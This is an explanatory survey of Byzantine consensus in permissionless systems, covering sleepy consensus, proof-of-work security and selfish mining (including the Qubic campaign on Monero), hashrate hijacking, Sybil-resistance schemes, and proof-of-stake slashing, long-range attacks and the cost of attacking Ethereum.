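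Efron, Neu and Pitassi use verifiable delay functions. These are calculations whose steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't speed them up, but anyone can check the result quickly. Awake members extend chains of these calculations, with each calculation starting from a result that another member has signed. Nobody can know the thousandth result before the thousandth time step, so a member who signs it must have been awake around then or later. Honest members ignore votes from anyone without a recent result. To reduce the number of messages, each honest member extends only a random sample of the chains, large enough that it almost certainly includes an honest member's chain.

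The resulting protocol works as long as fewer than half the members awake around any given time are Byzantine. PoSAT, an older protocol that also uses delay functions, withstands only about 27% under the same assumptions. The new protocol's weak point is that Efron, Neu and Pitassi assume the attacker's hardware cannot compute the delay function any faster than honest members' hardware. An attacker with a faster chip could compute and sign future results early.

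*Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) avoids delay functions. Suppose Ann wants to know whether Carl is awake. She sends him a fresh random number and he signs it. He could not have guessed the number, so he must have been awake after she sent it. But his signature doesn't prove to Ben that Carl was awake recently, because Ann might have chosen the number last week and collected the signature then. So Ben gives Ann a random number of his own, and she sends both numbers to Carl. If Carl signs both, Ann knows that he is awake and that she can convince Ben by forwarding the signature.

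Nieto and colleagues call the method graded wakeness, because each extra round of forwarding adds a grade of shared knowledge. Their protocol needs three grades:

1. In round 0, each member sends a random number to everyone.
2. In rounds 1 and 2, members forward all the numbers they have received.
3. In round 3, each member who has been awake since round 0 signs every number received so far and sends out the signatures.
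4. In round 4, each member makes a strict list of everyone who has signed all the numbers that this member had received by round 2.
5. In round 5, each member makes a middle list of everyone who has signed all the numbers that this member had received by round 1.
6. In round 6, each member makes a loose list of everyone who has signed this member's own number.

Ben forwarded every number he had by round 1, so they all reached Ann by round 2. Everyone on Ann's strict list has signed all of these numbers, and is therefore also on Ben's middle list. By the same reasoning, everyone on Ben's middle list is on Ann's loose list.

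Members also send out their votes and forward the votes they receive. Ann accepts a value with high confidence if the votes for it from her strict list are more than half of all the votes from her loose list. She doesn't count the support of anyone who voted for two values. Ben's middle list contains all the supporters Ann counted, and no more voters in total than her loose list, so he sees a majority for the same value. Ann and Ben can rely on this without knowing how many members are awake, whereas in a permissioned system they would rely on the fact that any two quorums overlap.

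The full protocol repeats this kind of vote until the members agree. It works if, at every moment, the honest members who stay awake from 13 rounds before to 13 rounds after outnumber all the Byzantine members awake at any time in the later 13 rounds. Otherwise, attendance can vary freely.

With a small change, Byzantine members can also become honest again, as a Bitcoin miner can by going back to the longest chain. A reformed member may have signed votes in advance that contradict its new ones, which makes it look dishonest. Nieto and colleagues solve this by having members sign their votes together with the random numbers, so that old votes no longer count. The protocol also picks leaders by lottery, and an attacker who has controlled every member at some point could know all the results beforehand. They therefore assume that, often enough, there is a member whose lottery ticket the attacker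 hasn't seen. Without this assumption the protocol might never finish, but it would stay safe.

This settles a theoretical question more than a practical one. Nieto and colleagues leave reducing the delays and the number of messages to later work. Their result also requires a synchronous network and, most importantly, a fixed list of eligible members. Graded wakeness shows which keys on the list are in use, but something else has to keep Sybils off the list. If the list can change as people trade stake, old keys become dangerous again, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that proof-of-stake protocols then do need time-based cryptography.

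### What it costs to let people come and go

*Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (Efron, Neu and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast a group can accept a message from an honest leader in two cases: when the number of participants is unknown, and when the participants change during the run. In the obvious two-round method, the leader sends everyone a value, and then everyone reports what they received. This can be made to work with any Byzantine share up to one half if the participants are unknown but the same ones stay online throughout, but the limit drops to about 38.2% if they come and go.

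Suppose a protocol is meant to withstand up to 40% Byzantine participants. Ann hears from 100 participants, of whom 60 report the leader's value and 40 report that they received nothing. If the leader is honest, those 40 are Byzantine and Ann should accept the value. But all 100 may be honest and the leader Byzantine, having sent the value to only 60 of them. Another 65 Byzantine participants may be hiding from Ann. Counting the leader, that makes 66 Byzantine participants out of 166, just under 40%. Those 65 can tell everyone else that the leader sent a different value, and their reports would outnumber the 60 honest ones.

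In general, if the protocol must withstand a Byzantine share ρ, then for each participant Ann hears from, there are 1 − ρ honest reports and up to ρ/(1 − ρ) hidden Byzantine participants. These two quantities are equal when (1 − ρ)² = ρ, which gives ρ = 1 − 1/φ ≈ 0.382, where φ is the golden ratio.

When the same participants stay online for both rounds, they can send a sign of life in each round and pass on those they receive. Ann then counts only participants whose sign of life a majority has relayed, so no one can hide from some participants and vote in front of others. When participants come and go, they need a third round to bring the limit back up to one half. Without it, the limit is about 12 percentage points lower. Either effect is in addition to any loss from not knowing how many participants there are.

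Not knowing the numbers lowers fault tolerance in other tasks too. Efron and colleagues also studied groups whose honest members all start with the same value and want to confirm it in a single round. Such a group can withstand a third of its members being Byzantine if everyone knows how many there are, but only about 29.3% if they don't.

### Halting or splitting

When half the participants fall silent, the rest can stop or carry on. By Theorem 7.2, no protocol can make the right choice in every case, so the designer has to decide which mistake to risk. Algorand and Tendermint need a quorum and halt without one. In Bitcoin and Ouroboros, participants extend the longest chain of payments they know of, which doesn't require counting everyone. Both keep going with however few participants remain, but if the silent half was still running and only disconnected, the record splits in two.

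Halting is the better choice if conflicting results would be expensive or hard to undo, as with transfers between banks. Carrying on makes sense if people can correct a wrong result later and an outage would do more harm than the error. Designers who choose to halt should know how much honest stake can go offline before the system stops. Those who choose to carry on should tell users how long a break in communication could last before a confirmed payment is no longer safe.

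Ethereum offers two kinds of guarantee instead of choosing one for everybody. Whichever participants are online extend an available chain, and a second layer of voting finalises part of that chain once two thirds of the stake has approved it. Neu, Tas and Tse analysed a protocol with both kinds of guarantee. It is safe and live in a synchronous network even if many participants are offline, and in a partially synchronous network if the honest stakeholders are online. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden use Ethereum to show that one protocol can offer different guarantees in different settings.

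If a cable fault cut off European stakeholders from American ones, and each group held half the stake, both sides would keep extending the available chain, but neither could finalise anything. Once the cable worked again, everyone would settle on one side's version of the chain, and payments that appeared only in the other could disappear. A café that had accepted such a payment would lose the price of a coffee, but an exchange that waits for finalisation before releasing large sums would only be delayed.

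## Charging computing power for influence

In Bitcoin, anyone can add to the payment record by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. This method, called proof of work, began as a proposal against junk email. In 1993 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that senders should do a small computation for every message. Someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice, but someone who sends ten million would need a lot of computers. In 2005 Aspnes, Jackson and Krishnamurthy used puzzles to limit how many identities an attacker can bring into a group. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) used them to choose who writes the next part of the record.

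### The puzzle and the longest chain

Participants who solve Bitcoin's puzzles are called miners. They add payments to the record in blocks, as follows:

1. A miner collects recent payments into a block, along with the hash of the previous block and the address that will receive the reward.
2. The miner adds an arbitrary number, hashes the result and checks whether the hash is below a certain target. If it isn't, the miner changes the number and tries again.
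3. A miner who succeeds sends the block to everyone else. They need only one hash to check the solution.
4. The other miners accept the block by starting to work on one that follows it.

Nobody knows a better way to find a hash that starts with a required number of zeros than trial and error. If the hash must start with 20 binary zeros, about one attempt in a million succeeds. Bitcoin's requirement is much stricter. Its miners together make about 10²¹ attempts per second and still need ten minutes on average to find a block.

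The target changes with the amount of hardware. Every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, participants compute a new target from the times recorded in the blocks. If the blocks took eight minutes each instead of ten, the puzzle becomes 25% harder. New machines therefore don't produce more blocks in the long run, and a miner's income depends on its share of the total hashrate.

Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time, and the chain splits. Each participant works on the block it received first but keeps the other, and switches if the other branch becomes longer. Blocks on the losing branch become orphans and earn their miners nothing. Harding points out in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* that "longest" is imprecise because blocks can take different amounts of work. The software follows the branch that took the most work, since otherwise an attacker could win with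 a long series of easy blocks.

### Why extra identities gain nothing

A miner who splits into a thousand identities also has to split the hardware between them, so together the identities find no more blocks than the miner did before. They can't share a solution either, because the hash covers the reward address. Changing the address on a solved block changes the hash and almost certainly invalidates the solution.

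Douceur's Lemma 1 still holds in Nakamoto's design, where a machine that is a thousand times as fast has a thousand times the influence. Lemma 2, under which one processor can pass any number of tests in turn, matters only if passing a test once gives an identity lasting influence. Here, a miner who solves a block gains only that block. The next puzzle contains the hash of the latest block, so nobody can start on it early, and the time a processor spends on it under one name cannot also be used under another.

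The drawback is that miners must keep computing continuously, and they would use just as much electricity if nobody ever wanted to attack. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) reports that in May 2020 Bitcoin was using electricity at a rate of 57.92 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Bangladesh.

### How long to wait

An attacker can try to spend the same money twice by paying a merchant and secretly building a branch in which the money goes elsewhere. Once the goods have arrived, the attacker publishes the branch. If it is longer than the public one, everyone switches to it and the payment disappears. Merchants protect themselves by waiting for several blocks to confirm the payment, counting the block that contains it.

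Let q be the attacker's share of the hashrate and p = 1 − q the honest share. Each new block brings the attacker one block closer with probability q and puts the attacker one block further behind with probability p. Let r be the probability of ever making up a single block. Either the attacker finds the next block, or honest miners find it and the attacker has to make up two, so r = q + pr². The solutions are r = 1 and r = q/p. The smaller one is correct, so an attacker who is z blocks behind catches up with probability (q/p)^z if q is less than p, and with certainty otherwise.

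From five blocks behind, an attacker with 10% of the hashrate catches up with probability (1/9)⁵, or about 0.002%. With 30% the probability is (3/7)⁵, or 1.4%. These figures are too optimistic for the merchant, because the attacker starts mining when the payment goes out. While honest miners find five blocks, an attacker with 30% finds 2.1 on average and sometimes more. Nakamoto allowed for this by averaging over the number k that the attacker finds in the meantime. If λ = zq/p is the average, the attacker succeeds with probability

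1 − Σ e^(−λ) (λ^k / k!) (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z.

| Confirmations | Attacker with 10% | Attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.2% |
| 24 | practically zero | just under 0.1% |

To keep the risk below 0.1%, a merchant must wait for five blocks (50 minutes) against the smaller attacker and 24 blocks (four hours) against the larger one. No wait is long enough against an attacker with more than half the hashrate.

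### What an honest majority guarantees

Nakamoto's calculation treats honest miners as a single team. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2024), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, object that an attacker can also try to divide them, so that they work on different branches. They analysed a network with any attacker behaviour, a fixed number of miners (which the miners themselves needn't know) and messages that arrive quickly compared with the time between blocks. If the attacker has less than half the hashrate, three properties hold with very high probability:

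- If honest miners ignore the last k blocks, their chains agree. The chance of an exception falls exponentially as k grows.
- The chain keeps growing at some minimum rate.
- An attacker who holds a share α of the hashrate contributes at most about α/(1 − α) of the blocks.

Together, these properties make the ledger safe and live. The last property still allows an attacker with a third of the hashrate to produce up to half the blocks, and one with 40% to produce up to two thirds. Payments still go through, because honest miners find some blocks and include them. But if miners use blocks to vote, honest votes are certain to win only when the attacker has less than a third of the hashrate. Garay and colleagues raised this limit to one half by having miners record their votes with separate proofs of work. Each hash attempt counts toward both a block and a vote, so the attacker can't gain by moving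 effort from one to the other.

Slow messages reduce the share of computing power that the network can withstand in an attacker's hands. Suppose a block takes ten seconds to reach everyone. Honest miners who haven't received it yet may find a competing block, and one of the two is wasted. An attacker building a secret branch avoids this waste. If all blocks together arrive every T seconds on average and the attacker has a share α of the computing power, the attacker needs T/α seconds per block, while the honest chain in the worst case needs T/(1 − α) + 10. The two are equal at α = 49.8% with ten-minute blocks, 47.9% with one-minute blocks and 38.2% with ten-second blocks. Dembo and colleagues, and separately Gaži, Kiayias and Russell, proved in 2020 that this kind of race between the two chains gives the exact limit. Bitcoin's slow blocks therefore provide a safety margin, and cryptocurrencies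 with faster blocks have a smaller one.

### Selfish mining

Garay and colleagues' theorems assume that most miners follow the protocol, and don't cover whether doing so is profitable. In 2013 Eyal and Sirer showed that a miner with less than half the hashrate can earn more than its share by hiding blocks. A selfish miner who finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one, while everybody else wastes effort on a block that the hidden one may replace. If the selfish miner gets two blocks ahead and the others then find one, the selfish miner publishes both, and the others' block becomes an orphan. If the others find a block when the selfish miner is only one ahead, the selfish miner publishes immediately and the two branches are tied.

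The result depends on γ, the share of honest hashrate that works on the selfish miner's branch in a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculated that a selfish miner with a share α of the hashrate gets the following share of the blocks that end up in the chain:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

Selfish mining pays if the miner's share of blocks, R, is greater than its share of the hashrate, α. This happens when α is above (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). The threshold is one third if the selfish miner loses every tie that honest miners decide (γ = 0), and one quarter if it wins half of them (γ = ½). With 40% of the hashrate and γ = 0, a selfish miner gets 48% of the blocks. Other miners then have a reason to join it, which could eventually give it a majority. At first, though, the selfish miner only produces orphans, and it earns more per hour only after the difficulty falls in response.

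In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' hardware to outside tasks, tried selfish mining on Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, and advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, checked this claim using blocks from Monero nodes and data that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network. Monero hides who receives a mining reward, but after each week Qubic published the keys that reveal its own rewards. Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. Qubic's share passed 50% only in a few separate hours and never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

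Qubic didn't profit from mining this way either. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of sustained selfish mining, in which Qubic had an estimated 28.3% of the hashrate. Its hidden blocks usually reached other nodes after the competing ones, so γ was close to zero. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts 24.6% of the blocks in the chain under these conditions, and Qubic got 25.8%. Even counting the easier puzzles that followed each period, it ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining. At eleven heights, it also mistakenly mined two blocks on the same parent, which then competed with each other.

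Monero users responded by reconstructing hidden blocks from Qubic's network traffic and publishing them early. Qubic first encrypted its messages and later left the payments out of the blocks it shared with its miners, so users could no longer reconstruct the blocks in time. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether the users' efforts affected Qubic's income.

The campaign fits the theory well, since 28% is below the threshold of one third. But users still faced more orphans and deeper reversals of the chain, so a designer shouldn't assume that nobody will attempt an attack that loses money. Qubic may have wanted publicity, or hoped to gain from damage to Monero. Monero's price fell only 1.0% over the period, while the price of Qubic's own currency fell 43.2%.

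### Rented and hijacked hashrate

The bound of one half applies to the hashrate currently mining a chain, which can change within hours. In 2020 Ethereum Classic, a small offshoot of Ethereum, had only a few percent of Ethereum's hashrate but used almost the same puzzle, so plenty of suitable hardware could be rented. In early August an attacker replaced 3,693 of its blocks, about twelve hours of payments. The analytics company Bitquery estimated that the attacker paid $192,000 for rented hashrate and spent $5.6 million twice. Two more attacks that month replaced over 4,000 and over 7,000 blocks.

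Anyone assessing such a system should therefore compare its honest hashrate with what outsiders could rent, as well as with what its current miners own. A chain is most exposed when a much larger one uses the same hardware. Bitcoin is safer in this respect because it runs on specialised machines and no larger network uses them.

However, few Bitcoin miners decide what their machines work on. A single modern machine would find a block about once a century, so miners join pools, which share out the rewards. The pool's operator usually assembles the blocks and sends the miners puzzles to solve. In 2025 the developer known as b10c estimated that six pools produced more than 95% of Bitcoin's blocks, after grouping pools that appeared to pass on another pool's work. The largest, Foundry, had about 30%, which is enough to profit from selfish mining if the pool can win a fair share of ties. Members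 can leave a pool if they notice misbehaviour, and many left GHash.io in 2014 when it came close to half the hashrate. They can also look for hidden blocks, because each puzzle contains the hash of the block it extends.

In November 2026 an attacker diverted hashrate from a pool without the miners' consent. The pool operator Braiins lists 24 episodes in its *SECURITY ALERT* of 25 November. In 19 of them, mostly in Brazil and Argentina, the attacker diverted between 120 and 400 mining sites at a time. Four more on 20 November, mostly in Europe, each affected between 1,050 and 1,600 sites and lasted from 6 to 49 minutes. The remaining episode, in Brazil, lasted three minutes.

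Internet providers tell each other which addresses they can reach, and their routers follow the most specific announcement. The pool's addresses belonged to a range of 4,096, and the attacker announced a route to 256 of these, so miners' traffic went to an imposter server. The miners used an old protocol, Stratum V1, which has no encryption and no way to check the server's identity. CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) explains that the server handed out genuine puzzles from another large pool and submitted the solutions under the attacker's account. The miners' machines ran at full speed, and their owners paid for the electricity. At the attack's peak, the attacker controlled about one in 550 of Bitcoin's hash attempts, and the attack stole less than $17,000 in rewards, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026).

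CoinLab concludes that the attack didn't threaten Bitcoin's consensus. That is right for a share of 0.2%, but hijacking hashrate is more dangerous than renting it because hijacking moves hashrate from honest miners to the attacker. An attacker who already has 30% of the hashrate would need outside machines equal to another 40% of the original total to match the honest miners, but would need to hijack only 20%. Braiins found similar false routes for addresses that host most of the large pools. Miners can protect themselves with Stratum V2, which encrypts the connection and verifies the pool, or with an encrypted form of Stratum V1 that checks the pool's certificate.

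### Puzzles that buy membership

In Bitcoin, solving a puzzle lets a participant add a block. Other systems need a list of members, for example because they use quorums or store files with several participants. Aspnes and colleagues used puzzles to draw up such a list. All honest participants should end up with the same list, it should include every one of them, and the attacker's share of the entries should be roughly proportional to its share of the computing power. Their method takes three rounds, and the amount of puzzle work each honest participant does is independent of the group's size.

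Requiring people to solve a puzzle only once can't keep such a list accurate for long. Suppose an attacker with 10% of the computing power can earn 10 identities a day while honest participants earn 90. If identities never expire and honest participants stop at 90, the attacker can collect identities for 20 days, then add all 200 to the list and hold 69% of it. *Tiny Groups Tackle Byzantine Adversaries* (Jaiyeola, Patron and colleagues, 2017) treats this stockpiling as the main threat. In the system it describes, identities expire, so members have to keep earning new ones.

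Regular payments have to be high enough for the worst attack that the designer expects, and honest members pay them even if it never comes. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, give the example of REMP, an earlier scheme. If the attacker holds one eighteenth of the resources, honest members have to spend 17 times the attacker's maximum budget, all the time. Their own algorithm, Ergo, raises the price only when many identities arrive:

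1. A newcomer solves a puzzle whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that joined recently. "Recently" means the average time between two honest arrivals, which Ergo estimates from how fast the membership turns over.
2. When the number of arrivals and departures since the last purge exceeds one eleventh of the membership at that time, everyone has to solve a puzzle of difficulty 1 at the same moment.
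3. Ergo removes anyone who doesn't solve it in time.

The purge satisfies Douceur's condition that everyone must be tested at once. It removes most Sybils because an attacker with limited hardware can't solve thousands of puzzles simultaneously.

In a network with 10,000 honest members, where one leaves and is replaced every minute, a purge happens about every seven and a half hours if nobody attacks. The table gives the rough amount of computing work per minute for this network, measured in puzzles of difficulty 1, if the estimate of honest arrivals is correct. It leaves out the attacker's work on purges.

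| Sybils joining per minute | Attacker pays | All honest members together pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 120 | 140 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 1,200 |

The computing power an attacker needs grows with the square of the number of Sybils, because each Sybil requires more as their number rises. Honest members use computing power mainly for purges, whose frequency grows only in proportion to arrivals. If the attacker spends T units of computing power per second and J honest members join per second, the honest members spend on the order of √(TJ) + J. When a large attacker spends a hundred times more, honest members therefore spend only about ten times more. Without an attack, their spending is proportional to J, so it is low in a network whose members rarely change. Gupta and colleagues report in their survey that no algorithm in a large class can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

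In simulations based on arrivals and departures in Bitcoin, Ethereum, BitTorrent and Gnutella (a file-sharing network), honest members under heavy attack used up to 100 times less computing power with Ergo than with earlier methods. They used up to 1,000 times less when Ergo also turned away newcomers that a classifier, assumed to be right 98% of the time, labeled as Sybils.

Gupta and colleagues prove that Sybils always stay below one sixth of the membership if the attacker has at most one eighteenth of the resources. That leaves a quorum protocol with a one-third fault bound some room for ordinary faults. But honest members have to be online for every purge, and a server or a committee of members has to set the puzzles and check the answers. The committee version is still theoretical, because a network of 10,000 would need a committee of more than 30,000 under the constants in the proof.

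### Puzzles that do useful work

Some designers have tried to put the computing to use by replacing hashes with problems that somebody wants solved. In 2018 Ball and colleagues published puzzles based on three such problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM), finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and finding two perpendicular vectors. They proved that the puzzles have no shortcut if standard hypotheses about the difficulty of these problems are true. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the hypotheses for 3SUM and shortest paths, with a proof that an Anthropic model had found. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month removed the main reason to believe the hypothesis about perpendicular vectors. The new algorithms are barely faster so far. For 3SUM the number of steps falls from about n² to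 n^1.9992, which saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring overheads. But Ball and colleagues' proof no longer rules out a much better algorithm, and anyone who found one could gain more influence than their hardware should give them. Hash puzzles are unaffected because they rest on a separate assumption, that nobody can find a low enough hash faster than by trial and error.

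## Charging locked-up money for influence

In a proof-of-stake system, participants gain influence by locking up currency as a stake, which they get back later if they follow the rules. This uses little electricity because nobody has to solve puzzles. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. The ledger records each participant's stake, so unlike hashrate, it is visible to everyone, and the protocol can confiscate it.

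### From deposit to withdrawal

Details vary, but a proof-of-stake system that uses quorums works roughly as follows:

1. A participant pays a deposit and names a public key. Once the deposit is part of the record, the key belongs to a validator, which is an identity that may vote.
2. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its deposit.
3. For every new block, the protocol picks a validator to propose it, usually by a lottery weighted by stake.
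4. The other validators check the block and sign votes for it. The block is final once validators with at least two thirds of the total stake have voted for it. In Ethereum this takes about 15 minutes, according to Saraswat and Nag (2025), in *SoK*.
5. A validator who wants to leave requests a withdrawal and waits. The protocol can still confiscate the deposit during this time.

The one-third bound now applies to coins instead of members. If the total stake is 900 coins, a quorum is 600, and any two quorums share at least 300 coins. The system is therefore safe and live as long as Byzantine participants hold fewer than 300 coins and all honest participants are online, as Theorem 9.1 assumes. Splitting a deposit gives a participant no extra influence, because 90 deposits of one coin carry the same weight as one deposit of 90.

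However, payments can change who holds the stake, and late messages can change which payments go through. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give an example. Suppose Dana, Ann, Ben and Carl have one coin each, and only Dana is Byzantine. In each of four rounds, everyone pays one coin to the next person, and Carl pays Dana, so nobody should end up richer. But if certain messages are delayed, the others may confirm only one payment by Ann, two by Ben and three by Carl, which leaves Dana with all four coins. Under partial synchrony, knowing that Dana would hold a small share if every payment went through is not enough for any protocol to rule this out (Theorem 11.1). Honest participants can prevent it by spending money only after the payments that brought it to them are confirmed.

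### Voting for both sides

A Bitcoin miner who works on two branches of the chain has to divide their hardware between them. In proof of stake, supporting a branch only requires signing, which takes almost no computation, so a stakeholder can support both branches at full strength. Without a penalty, supporting both is the sensible choice because it earns the reward whichever branch wins. But when everyone else supports both branches, an attacker with a small stake can decide the winner by supporting only one.

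The usual remedy is slashing, in which the protocol confiscates some or all of a validator's deposit if the validator signs two contradictory votes. The signed votes are the evidence, but they don't show whether the double signing was deliberate, so an operator who runs a spare machine with the same key may sign twice by mistake and lose money.

Evidence alone isn't enough. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, give three requirements for slashing:

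- Whenever honest participants accept conflicting results, there must be proof against at least some of the culprits.
- Honest participants must receive the proof before the culprits can withdraw their deposits.
- Honest participants must then agree on a corrected record without those deposits, while the culprits are still trying to interfere.

Many quorum protocols meet the first requirement. Budish and colleagues found that Tendermint's two rounds of voting don't guarantee the second requirement, but that three rounds do if the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. To meet the third requirement, they adapted Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol, which works however many members are faulty.

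Failing to vote is harder to punish than double voting because a missing vote may just be late. When blocks stop becoming final, Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of validators that seem to be offline. Suppose validators with 40% of the stake stop voting. The other 60% is short of the two-thirds quorum, but once the silent validators have lost a quarter of their deposits, the active ones hold 60/90 of the remaining stake, which is two thirds.

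This inactivity leak gives stakeholders a reason to stay online, but it is dangerous in a very long network failure. If a broken cable splits the network into two sides with equal stake, each side treats the other as offline. Once each has deducted half of the other's deposits, both can finalise blocks alone, and the two records may conflict.

### Buying old keys

Slashing only deters people who still have a deposit. Someone who sold all their coins years ago has nothing to lose, but their old private key can still sign messages that look years old. In a long-range attack, the attacker buys or steals such keys and uses them to write a new history, with valid signatures, in which the old owners sold their coins to the attacker. Efron and Pitassi assume that members never hand over their keys, because doing so would put their stake at risk. That reason doesn't apply to someone who has already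 sold their coins.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's Theorem 10.1 shows that any proof-of-stake protocol is vulnerable to long-range attacks if its only cryptographic tools are time-malleable, meaning that they return their output immediately and would return the same output at any other time. Normal signatures and hash functions are examples. The result holds even if the network is synchronous, all honest stakeholders are always online, and the attacker starts with no coins and can corrupt only people who have sold theirs.

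The proof starts with two possible histories in which everyone is honest. In the first, the original owners sell all their coins to Ann's group, and in the second, to Ben's group. If the first history really happens and the attacker then corrupts the original owners, they can instantly produce all the messages of the second, because their tools are fast and don't depend on the date. The complete set of messages is then the same as if the second history had really happened and the first had been forged afterward. The two sets of sales conflict, so a rule based only on the messages must reject some of the real sales in at least one of these cases. The theorem states that a protocol can't keep its probability of failure below one quarter.

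Participants who were online the whole time could go by which messages arrived first. A newcomer can't, because both histories arrive at once.

The simplest of the three main remedies is a checkpoint. A newcomer asks people who have been active for a long time for the hash of a recent block, and ignores any history that doesn't contain it. The newcomer is therefore trusting a small outside authority, such as a friend, an exchange or the software's developers, to answer honestly. The checkpoint also has to be recent enough that the validators who voted for it haven't withdrawn their deposits.

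Another remedy is for validators to use a new key for each period and erase the old one, so that they have no old keys to sell later. This works only if they erase the keys while they are still honest. Nobody can check that they did, and a validator who expects to sell its keys has a reason to keep copies.

Finally, validators can build delay functions into the chain, so that a false history takes a long time to compute. Rewriting four years of history takes about four years if the attacker's hardware is no faster than everyone else's, but less than five months with a chip ten times as fast.

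### Why running costs are a weak defence

A designer who knows the fault bound also needs to know whether an attacker could afford to exceed it. Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that if attackers lose nothing after an attack, an open system is either insecure or extremely expensive.

Suppose honest participants provide N units of a resource, each unit costs c per block, and the system pays out a total reward of d per block. People join until they break even, so Nc = d. An attacker who needs A times the honest resource for T blocks pays ANcT, which equals AdT. An attack that brings in V is therefore unprofitable only if AdT is greater than V.

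Budish puts Bitcoin's reward at about $250,000 per block in recent years. An attacker who slightly outpaces honest miners for ten blocks therefore pays about $2.5 million. Deterring a $1 billion theft would require a reward of $100 million per block, or more than $5 trillion a year. The attacker also collects rewards for the blocks in the winning chain, so the net cost may be close to zero.

The argument also applies to proof of stake, where c is the return a coin could have earned elsewhere. This forgone return is the attacker's only cost, because the attacker can sell the coins afterwards.

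Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards and so needs enough of them at all times to stop the largest possible robbery. Ordinary banks also rely on police, who protect many buildings at once, and on courts, which deter most robbers without having to try them.

Budish estimates that an attack costs 1,000 to 10,000 times more if attackers also lose their equipment or deposits. This may explain why nobody has attacked the largest cryptocurrencies in this way. Nakamoto expected that the fall in the value of their own coins would deter attackers. But a collapse hurts honest holders just as much, and someone who has bet against the currency would profit from it. Budish and colleagues also think the evidence that double-spending makes prices collapse is weak.

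### When only the attacker pays

Budish and colleagues asked when a protocol can ensure that an attacker who causes conflicting results loses money and honest participants don't. The table shows what they proved.

| Network | Honest stakeholders | Attacker's share | Can the protocol punish only the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | may be offline | one half or more | no |
| Partially synchronous | always online | one third or more | no |
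| Synchronous, with very long delays allowed in an emergency | always online | less than two thirds | yes |

In the first case, suppose two groups have equal stakes. One group attacks by acting as if it had never heard from the other and building its own record, which it publishes later. A latecomer can't tell which group was honest, so a rule that punishes the attackers would, with the roles reversed, punish the honest group. Every longest-chain protocol, including Bitcoin, has this problem. Proof of stake alone therefore doesn't make slashing reliable, and Ethereum also needed its layer of quorum votes.

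In the second case, attackers with a third of the stake use a slow network to get two honest groups to confirm conflicting payments, just as 34 Byzantine members out of 100 could. If the delay lasts long enough, the attackers can sell their coins before anyone notices and so escape even punishments that would also hurt honest participants.

The positive result assumes two limits on communication time. Messages normally arrive within seconds, and the protocol runs at that speed. In an emergency, honest participants can still reach each other within some longer known time, such as two weeks, by phone or through the news if necessary. Withdrawals must take longer than this second limit. The second assumption seems reasonable for a large public system whose operators watch the news, but less so for a small network of machines that nobody monitors.

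The limit is two thirds because an attacker with that much stake can form a quorum alone. Budish describes such an attacker as controlling the protocol's legal system. A larger quorum raises the limit but makes the system easier to halt. For example, a protocol that only has to stay live against attackers with less than 20% of the stake can punish attackers with up to 80%.

Slashing also makes bribery harder. Deb and colleagues argue that without it, a small bribe can be enough. Each validator knows that the currency may collapse if many others accept, but its own refusal does little to prevent that. With slashing, a validator that accepts the bribe risks its own deposit, so the briber has to offer much more.

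### The price of a third of Ethereum

Ethereum's validators held a record 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of all ETH, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). One ETH was worth about $2,070 on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026). At that price, one third of the validators' ETH, 14.6 million, was worth about $30.2 billion.

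This is the cost if the attacker buys out existing validators. An outsider who deposits new coins also makes the pool bigger, so they must deposit half as much as the honest stake, just as an attacker needs half as many Sybils as there are honest members. That comes to 21.9 million ETH, or $45.3 billion. The real cost would be higher, because buying 28% of all the ETH that isn't already locked up would drive up the price.

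The pool now contains 65.7 million ETH, and a quorum is 43.8 million. If a network failure divides the honest validators into two equal groups, the attacker can vote with both and make each group finalise a different block. The attacker has then voted twice with every coin. If the protocol confiscates the full deposit for this, the attacker loses $45.3 billion and the honest validators lose nothing.

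Without slashing, the attacker would give up only the return on the money. At Ethereum's yield of 2.63% a year in the third quarter of 2026, that is $1.2 billion a year on this sum, and the attacker earns much of it back in rewards while behaving normally.

The attacker would also struggle to withdraw its stake before being slashed. *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) reports that about 786,000 ETH was waiting to leave staking in early October 2026, with a delay of nearly 14 days. At that rate, 21.9 million ETH would take more than a year to withdraw. Ethereum's developers were considering EIP-8061, a proposal to speed up withdrawals, which would help ordinary customers but leave less time to slash an attacker.

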